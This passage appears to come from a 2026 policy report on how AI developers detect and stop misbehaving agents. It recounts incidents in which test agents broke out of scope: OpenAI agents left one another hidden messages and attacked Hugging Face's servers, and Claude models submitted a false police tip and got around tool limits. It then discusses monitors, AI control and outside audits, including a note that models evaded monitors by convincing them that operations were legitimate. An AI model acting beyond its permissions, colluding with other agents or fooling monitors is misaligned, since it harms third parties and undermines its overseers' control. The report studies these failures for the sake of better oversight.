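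| 19 July | An alarm reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the attack | OpenAI, which notifies Hugging Face |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reports that Hugging Face had used its own AI to detect and investigate it. OpenAI's alarm came eight days after the intrusion began, in response to the models' activity on OpenAI's network. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice.

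Eight days is the most favourable count. If detection means that someone who could halt the tests recognised the behaviour, it took 68 days from the first message in May. The team that saw the messages and the internet access in late May had needed only about two weeks. So for more than seven weeks, some employees knew about the behaviour while the people in charge of the response did not know about it or did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI had already detected the behaviour but had no reliable way of telling the people who needed to know, so a better alarm wouldn't have solved the problem.

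OpenAI also ran these tests without the safeguards it uses on customers' versions of its models: standing instructions, automatic review of risky actions, and classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous content. Another program reads the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. OpenAI had applied it to many training runs and to most internal use of coding agents, but not to these tests. The company estimates that the program's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had by then improved the program using what it learned from the incident. The program also can't catch reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

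After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training that uses rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in such training or in a test. It is also writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

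The most useful change is a time limit. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects the people on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, the tests went on until somebody had a reason to stop them, but now anybody who wants to continue has to justify it. Half an hour is still long for fast agents, since the hundred agents in the example would take another 18,000 actions in that time. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, much like the circuit breakers in China's 2025 framework.

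### Anthropic and the false police tip

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the cases involving the outside partner. In October, Anthropic also disclosed less dramatic behaviour. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or got around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

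One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It filled in the form as though it might know something about a killing. The website marked the tip as spam, no investigator saw it, and the police learned of it from Anthropic.

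Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, shut down the automated process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. The delay was actually almost 12 weeks, since Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. The company may have spent the nine days checking the facts and contacting several agencies, but a short warning on the first day would have been enough for the police to look for the tip.

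Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. That seems right for the tip, but only because the police website's spam filter blocked it. Otherwise, detectives might have spent time on it, or a family might have heard about a false lead.

Unlike the failure at OpenAI, this one didn't happen during a cybersecurity test, and it involved one of Anthropic's smaller models, Haiku 4.5. A developer that concentrates its monitoring on its strongest models and most dangerous tests may well overlook such a case. On 9 September, 19 days before it found the tip, Anthropic had published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. Either the search hadn't covered that run, or nobody had judged the tip serious enough to report. Anthropic could have prevented the tip much more simply by letting the model read the chosen pages but not submit anything to them.

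Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for Claude in all internal testing, until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour. The measure is blunt but sensible, given that the company took ten weeks to notice a form. It makes tests of ordinary web tasks less realistic, so there will be pressure to end it. Anthropic itself will decide when detection is reliable enough, and it has not specified a detection rate or detection time that its monitoring must reach.

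### China's guidelines on AI agents

China had issued guidelines on AI agents two months before the July incidents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported that the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning body) released them on 8 May. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first Chinese document to treat agents as a separate subject of governance rather than as just another application of language models.

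The guidelines require developers to get better at discovering improper behaviour by an agent, intervening in it, blocking it and recovering from it, according to The Straits Times. The risks they list include "operational loss of control". The measures described above match these four tasks fairly well. Discovering improper behaviour depends on records and alerts. Intervening and blocking require someone with the authority to act, as well as limits that the agent can't remove. Recovering requires saved versions and a list of everything the agent has changed.

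The verbs also describe a sequence of steps, each of which depends on the one before. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI failed at the first step, so its ability to block the models was of no use for more than a week. Recovery is the least certain step because the developer may not be able to undo all the damage. OpenAI could rebuild its own systems, but a developer can't take back information its agent has already spread elsewhere.

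None of the four verbs has a time limit attached. A developer that cuts the time it takes to discover improper behaviour from ten weeks to five has improved its ability, as the guidelines ask, but is still far too slow. The Chinese title describes the document as "implementation opinions" (实施意见), a type of policy paper that directs officials and industry but normally carries no penalties of its own. The guidelines are also meant to promote agents. Their basic principles, listed in the city government's Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (2026), include being driven by innovation and led by applications as well as being "safe and controllable".

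Under the guidelines, users keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. This is clearest for consumer products, where a phone's owner, for example, can refuse to let an assistant book a flight. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) seems to have had mainly such products in mind, since its published answers to reporters began with phone assistants and similar products. Inside a laboratory, the user could be the employee who gave the agent its task, and she can overrule a decision only if she knows the agent is making it. An automated test with thousands of runs may have no user at all, so a developer that wants to apply the rule there has to name somebody as the user for each test.

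The user's final say also shouldn't cancel the developer's duty to block certain actions. An employee might approve an agent's plan to look for answers on another company's server because she wants the test finished. Both rules can hold if the user can always stop the agent or reject its plan, but can't authorise something the developer has forbidden.

### Should developers test models with the safeguards off?

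The cybersecurity tests at both companies used models whose safeguards had been deliberately reduced. If a model refuses to attack a computer, the tester learns little about whether it could. Anybody who stole the weights, or talked the model out of refusing, might then discover abilities that the developer had never measured. Frontier safety policies depend on such measurements, since a developer that underestimates a model's abilities will also choose safeguards that are too weak. OpenAI ran its July tests to measure these abilities, and Anthropic adds that some partners need models with reduced safeguards for defensive security work.

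But these tests also encourage the behaviour that makes them dangerous, because they reward a model for persisting and finding unexpected ways around obstacles. Testers also run them many thousands of times. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is.

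Nine in 43 is about 21%. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in its test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The two figures come from different models and tests, but they give an idea of the scale. If safeguards cut a 21% rate a hundredfold, 0.21% of runs would still go wrong. In 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one such run would be 1 − (1 − 0.0021)^1000, or about 88%. So when there are many runs, separation and monitoring are still needed even if the safeguards on the model's behaviour are very good.

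The case for removing safeguards applies only to those that change what the model is willing to do, because those distort the measurement. A sealed environment, a complete record and an alarm that reaches a person don't stop the model from doing the task as well as it can. OpenAI's July tests lacked the monitoring as well as the refusals, but measuring the model's abilities didn't require leaving out the monitoring. Monitoring can still affect the results, since a monitor that ends a run by mistake lowers the score, and a model that knows about the monitor may act differently. However, an occasional spoiled run does little harm, and testers can repeat it.

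Since the summer, Anthropic has used a classifier in its own tests that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a human. This lets the developer keep control of the run while the model's usual safeguards are off. By this standard, a test with reduced safeguards needs stronger containment than the finished product, but in July OpenAI had weaker containment for testing than for its finished product.

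The design of the test also matters. Of the 898 tasks in the July test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Anthropic now advises testers to confirm that each task has a solution, and OpenAI is training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. Removing every unsolved task would make it harder to measure the strongest models, so testers need to give a model an acceptable way to give up.

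Some tests need the real internet. For each one, Anthropic says it will work out with the outside tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope. If they can't, they should settle for a less realistic test.

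## Human review when AI systems do the research

Limited permissions and alarms can catch a model that does something forbidden, but they may miss one that does its assigned job badly, for instance by leaving a flaw in the program that scores the next model. A colleague used to read such code before anyone relied on it. AI systems now write most of the leading developers' code and run a growing share of their experiments, so people may approve work that nobody understands.

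*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. This definition doesn't require the person to understand the result. If this trend continued far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

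A reviewer in this position can still stop the work (what Sterz and colleagues call causal power), but she has no way of knowing that she should (she has lost what they call epistemic access).

### How fast the work is speeding up

The best outside evidence on the pace of AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from publication.

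METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. For now, this comes mainly from AI helping researchers, according to Globaia's summary of the findings. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

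Doubling the pace of AI progress probably takes much more than doubling each researcher's speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently the developer's methods use that power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If that matters as much as their labour, progress on methods grows only with the square root of labour, so improving methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour. The easy improvements then run out sooner, which raises the requirement to roughly ten times. Cotra considers this estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic's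 employees informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

If the figure is even roughly right, researchers will have trouble keeping up with review. A researcher who gets ten days' work done in a day also has ten days' work to check, so if she used to spend an hour a day checking, she would now need ten hours.

The tasks are getting longer as well. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the chart with tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. A model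 fails half its attempts at tasks the length of its time horizon, and somebody has to find out which attempts failed. A program can do this when the task has a checkable answer, but much research has no such answer, and models are weaker at it. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

On 10 November Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold for automated research in its own policy. The company meets this threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly done much to double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this judgment on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

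Relying on a forecast is reasonable here because by the time a benchmark reveals faster progress, the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. In August it had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, yet METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

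Asking the staff hasn't settled such questions. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic survey on model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. In the more worrying passage of the November filing, Anthropic warned that as Claude speeds up its work, the company might lose sight of some processes in ways that make them hard for any person or group to understand and control.

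### Why people can't read everything

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents that each produce 200 lines of code an hour, and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. The agents produce 200,000 lines an hour, so 500 reviewers would have to be reading at all times to keep up. The agents run all 168 hours of the week and an employee works about 40, so the developer would need about 2,100 people who did nothing but read code.

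Reading a random 2% needs only ten reviewers at a time. If the agents have made 50 bad changes independently of one another, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64,

or about 64%. If they have made only one, the chance is 2%. Random reading is therefore a decent way to discover a widespread habit, such as writing code that fools the tests, and almost useless against a single act of sabotage.

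Even these figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every bad change she reads. If she recognises half of them, the 64% falls to about 40% and the 2% to 1%.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of strain in 2,135 public AI-related repositories (shared collections of code) from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. The share of ordinary changes that a second person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, but the number of review comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its 2024 level for changes without detectable AI use and to 36% for changes with it. For accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools, the share of changes that anybody reviewed fell below 30%.

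A lower comment rate could mean that the code has improved, or that AI writes longer code with less in it to discuss. But output has risen to 2.8 times its old level while the comment rate has fallen to 46% of its old level, so the total number of comments is about 1.3 times what it was. This estimate is rough because the two figures describe slightly different groups, but it is about what one would expect if reviewers had a nearly fixed amount of attention to spread over almost three times as much code. The comment rate may have fallen further at large developers, which use more agents than public projects do, but they don't publish comparable figures.

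### How well people check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended what to do. When the computer missed an event, these students noticed the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. When it recommended something wrong, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

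The experiment is old, and its subjects were students in a simulator, not professional engineers. But a reviewer who receives a change with a note that all tests have passed is in much the same position, and she usually has less reliable evidence than those students had. An earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, is somewhat encouraging because people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of the bias.

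Using AI can also erode the knowledge that people need to check its work. In a randomised experiment in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on average in a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who worked without one. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. The experiment covered people learning something new, so it is weaker evidence about experts, but AI research constantly requires such learning.

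In a more direct comparison, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested in 2024 how well people and models found bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors paid to review the code caught fewer bugs than a model trained to criticise it. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The model was weak by today's standards, so the gap in bug-finding between models and people has probably grown.

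In 2022 Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the people overseeing them. He proposed that agencies be required to produce evidence that oversight works before using an algorithm, and that the public be able to review that evidence.

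Green had in mind decisions such as who gets bail, where nobody may learn for years whether the algorithm was wrong. Human review is easier to test on code, because a developer can plant faults and count how many its reviewers find. A developer that relies on human approval and has never measured how well it works is therefore harder to excuse.

### Examining the people

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. An independent auditor picks a "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of separate changes by AI agents. The people who directed the work and accepted its results have to answer for all of it, however much AI did.

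The auditor first studies the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team. The team then gets short notice, so that its members can't cram what they should have known when they approved the work. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, like a thesis defence, they explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display information, but not to answer the auditor's questions.

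The team must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the software and the process that led to it, but only needs to be familiar with the findings and their analysis. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the industry knows.

Auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the developer must pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its right to release anything and must withdraw earlier releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, partly because people who fear punishment hide what they don't know.

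The rule is attractive because it includes a stopping point. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has said what level would trigger a limit.

Like random reading, the audits can easily miss rare failures. Finding at least one failure with 99% probability takes 17 random audits if a quarter of all contributions would fail, but 90 if only 5% would. The audits can therefore reveal that a laboratory is losing its understanding across many teams, but they will probably miss a single team that has lost it.

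The audit also requires only that somebody on the team can answer each question. At Mara's company, the day-shift researcher knew that the model was fooling the tests. An audit of that run would probably have exposed the trick, which would have been very useful, but it wouldn't have required Mara, the only person with the stop button, to know about it. A team can pass and still fail the tracing condition if no single member has the whole picture. The auditors should at least examine whoever can halt the work. A team can also understand its work and still judge it badly, and Bodkin and colleagues explicitly don't count scientific errors as failures.

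Nobody has tried the method yet. The proposed pilot would include at least 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the developer's, which is very little for a company of this size. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the pilot found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. The auditors could partly settle this by also checking that a few people fail when examined on work they had no part in.

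### Reading with AI, slowing down, and saving approval for what matters

An AI reviewer can read all 200,000 lines. Suppose it ranks the changes by how suspicious they look, and ten people read the top 2%. If a bad change lands in that group four times out of five, the chance that one of them at least sees it rises from 2% to 80% with no extra staff. No other response raises that chance nearly as much.

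People will look where the AI points, as the students in the flight simulator did, and miss what it leaves out. A developer can reduce this problem by having people also read a random sample of the work, and by planting faults to measure how often the AI's ranking misses them. Reviewers also need to check the AI's summaries against the changes they describe, since someone who reads only the summary hasn't reviewed the change itself.

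The developer could also slow down. Ten reviewers can read everything that 20 agents write, so the developer would have to give up 98% of its agents to have people read everything. Few developers would accept that. Bodkin and colleagues mention a milder proposal, a compulsory delay before a new model may work on AI research. A delay helps only if people use it to study the model, and a developer that adopts one alone falls behind its rivals. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's original filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that its business plan depends on AI improving AI.

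Developers can reserve human approval for decisions that are hard to reverse. These would include starting a large training run, giving a model access to new systems, letting it act outside the company and publishing its weights. A faulty line of code is usually easy to replace, but if a flaw affects a model's training, the developer may not notice it, or may have to train the model again. Letting a new model review the work of its successors should also require human approval, because any fault in the reviewing model can affect every later check.

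杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that Anthropic has no plan to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human supervision and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The company is also considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. Human understanding is the important condition here, but 杨 doesn't say how Anthropic would test for it.

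Requiring human approval only for major decisions fails when harm builds up from small steps, as it did when the agent turned away students through a series of refusals that were each reasonable. A thousand minor changes to the training data can matter more than the decision to start the training run. The person who approves the run will also probably rely on a summary prepared by AI. Her approval is a useful check only if she has the time and independent evidence she would need to refuse.

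### Can people keep control if AI does the reviewing?

People who favour delegation can point out that control has never required reading everything, since even in 2020 the head of a large laboratory didn't read all the code. AI reviewers read every line and don't tire. A developer can also give them the same test ten thousand times, so it can know their error rate far better than its employees'. If there are 50 bad changes, an AI reviewer that catches 90% of them misses five, while ten people reading changes at random would see one on average and leave 49.

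The reviewer also does not have to be trustworthy in every respect. Bodkin and colleagues discuss the work of Greenblatt and colleagues on "AI control", which designs safeguards meant to work even if the model doing the research is trying to subvert them. Typically, a weaker model that people have more reason to trust checks a stronger one and passes the most suspicious cases to humans. The humans then control a small reviewing system and leave it to check the large volume of work.

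One argument against delegating review to AI systems is that they may miss the same errors. If each AI reviewer misses 10% of bad changes, three reviewers whose errors are independent would together miss only 0.1%. But if all the reviewers share a blind spot that covers 5% of bad changes, adding more of them cannot reduce the share missed below 5%. Shared blind spots are likely among models from the same developer because they learn from much the same text and rewards. Agents may also cooperate with one another. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents left one another messages for weeks.

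Planted faults don't solve this, because people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and a model may recognise a test. As the research gets harder, people may no longer be able to tell which of two results is right, and then nobody can measure the reviewer's error rate on the work that matters most. In 2020, the head of the laboratory could ask a colleague who had read the code. If only another model can answer her, she faces Gumbau Mezquita's objection that the supervisor needs a supervisor. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an addition to human review but not as a substitute for it. They know of no frontier developer that has documented the use in production of methods for supervising work beyond human ability.

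Most of the disagreement depends on whether people can still recognise a serious fault once somebody shows it to them. For most code, they still can. In those cases, delegating review to AI is compatible with control, and probably better than having tired people skim code, provided that the developer tests the AI reviewers with planted faults, draws them from different models and keeps the stop mechanism out of reach of both the reviewers and the AI systems doing the work. If an expert given a week couldn't tell whether a reviewer's warning was right, her approval adds nothing, and the developer should hold the work back until somebody can tell. METR's results suggest that models' judgement is weakest on open-ended research, which is also where people find a model's work hardest to check.

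## Checking a developer's control from outside

Much of the evidence about control so far has come from developers. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for incidents, and OpenAI estimated how early its own monitoring would have raised the alarm in July. Both accounts may be honest rather than flattering, but readers can't tell unless someone with nothing to gain has looked at the same evidence.

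### What to ask for

An outsider who wants to know whether a developer can stop its models should start by examining the last time someone stopped them. A useful record of that shutdown gives the date, who gave the order, how long the last copy took to halt, and anything that kept running. The outsider will learn even more by choosing when the next shutdown drill happens.

Mara's company could have given inspectors a record of monthly tests that showed no failures. To find the flaw, an outsider would have had to compare the systems connected to the button with a list that wasn't made for inspectors, such as the accounts that used computing power that week. The borrowed copy would have appeared only on the second list.

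An outsider can also check a developer's claims by sampling. Suppose a developer says it monitors all its agents, but 5% of their runs go unmonitored. If the outsider picks 60 runs at random and asks for the monitor's output on each, the chance of finding at least one unmonitored run is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This works only if the list of runs is complete. A developer can also discover gaps in its own records while answering an outside request, as Anthropic did when it assembled transcripts for METR.

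An incident log should let an outsider work out how long each incident took to detect. An empty log could mean that the laboratory is well run or that nobody there is looking for incidents. Planting a few faults and checking whether the laboratory logs them is a good way to find out which.

Outside auditors need to talk to a developer's staff as well as read its documents. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The Hugging Face case supports him. One team at OpenAI had known since late May that agents were getting onto the internet, and an interviewer who asked that team what had surprised them lately might have heard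 about it weeks before the intrusion. Auditors can also ask several employees separately who can stop a particular run. If the employees name different people, the developer has a problem, whatever its policy says.

Outsiders most often test the model itself. Such tests can show whether a model is able to do something dangerous, says Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, in 杨's account of a CNBC story. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, a tester may also need the model's instructions, tools and permissions, the controls around it, and logs of what it tried to do.

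Models may also behave differently for testers. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models answered people from AI laboratories more cautiously. Chiodo would therefore sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. He is right, but an outsider checking present control still needs the records of ordinary work.

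*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) suggests that developers make specific claims about their monitoring for outsiders to test. For example, a developer might claim that its monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent running without authorisation, and are trustworthy. An outsider can check coverage by sampling, but trustworthiness is much harder to check because developers often build the monitors from their own models.

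### What a written safety argument must show

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's case on misalignment, meaning that a model has aims or habits its developer didn't intend. The case has eight main claims. Simplified a little, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret, that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. It also claims that it has considered the important threats and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

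These claims could fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires the first three to be wrong and that each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the risk is one in a thousand. But a model that is better at acting in secret than Anthropic believes could also behave well in the tests for misalignment and get past the monitors. In the worst case, the other two claims fail whenever the first one does, and the risk is one in ten. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert abilities among the limitations of its assessment. A developer should also explain which of its claims would still hold if another failed.

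The developer should also explain what it would expect to see if a claim were false. For example, "Our monitors have found no sabotage" is good evidence if the monitors catch nine out of ten sabotage attempts planted as a test, but it is almost no evidence if nobody has planted any.

In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research, but would probably have rejected it on the company's evidence alone. METR's own tests supplied much of the missing evidence. Anyone who hears only that METR agreed will overestimate how well Anthropic's report supported its conclusion. Reviewers should therefore judge separately whether a developer's conclusion is right and how well its argument supports that conclusion.

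Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders are ready to verify companies' claims about loss of control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that these claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then judge the evaluators as well as the developer, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

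This partly conflicts with the proposal to test definite claims, but the two methods suit different problems. In a few days, an outsider can check a claim that monitors cover all internal use, but nobody would have thought to claim that agents weren't leaving one another messages.

### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's central claim was that on 15 July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage but did neither, and its feedback didn't change the reviewers' conclusions.

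So they checked the argument, which is only part of checking the control. They didn't interview staff or watch anybody stop a model.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the reviewers agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. This is weak reassurance, because a developer's main business is to remove those limits. The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk.

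One reason was that Anthropic measured covert abilities with benchmarks, which the reviewers considered a poor substitute for testing whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The benchmarks left out methods such as convincing a monitor that a harmful operation was legitimate, and models used such methods in later incidents. This gap matters because limited ability was the main reason for the low rating. Some incidents also matched a kind of hidden misalignment, confined to particular situations, from which Anthropic had expected little harm. The reviewers thought this cast doubt on its whole argument that such incidents were unlikely.

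The internal version contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded, which Anthropic left out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two routes to sabotaging safety research were more likely to be used, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too reassured. Details of how monitors fail could help somebody defeat them, so the omissions don't prove that Anthropic was trying to look better. But the reviewers had seen the details and still recommended publishing four of the redacted items.

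They also recommended that people attack the monitoring system end to end, as a misbehaving model might, to see what gets through. They wanted Anthropic to add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI could undermine the company's own decisions about safety. For example, if managers approve a training run based on a summary a model wrote, the model has some influence over whether the run goes ahead.

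### What the August report left out about speed

In November METR reviewed the section on automated research. Its staff had much more information this time, because Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data for a wider assessment that included the review.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

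The public sentence was defensible if taken literally, but it left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about, because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace. Outsiders who can read both versions can find this kind of problem without running any experiments.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its wider assessment. The stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

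Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research would increase the danger that METR was there to assess. But outside scientists can't check METR's judgement, even though METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team of evaluators with the same access could check it without publishing anything more.

### Evaluators with a desk inside

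Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a closer arrangement on 12 September. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wanted every leading developer to give independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) adds that they would have desks and badges. They could publish their main findings without editorial control and reveal what access they had or hadn't received. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the plan within hours and said his company would do the same.

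On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. 春夏冬 reports that six people now have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They are mainly excluded from customer data, legally privileged material and the internal structure of the models. Anthropic says it withholds the structure because evaluators also work for its competitors and the structure seldom matters when assessing risk, but it can make exceptions when it does. The six work under an enforceable contract, and other METR staff can't see what they see.

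Anthropic has sorted outside evaluators into three tiers. It decides what evaluators in the lowest tier may see, and they need its approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Those in the highest, so far only METR, also have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories in both upper tiers, and for METR it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one. According to Krywko, Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

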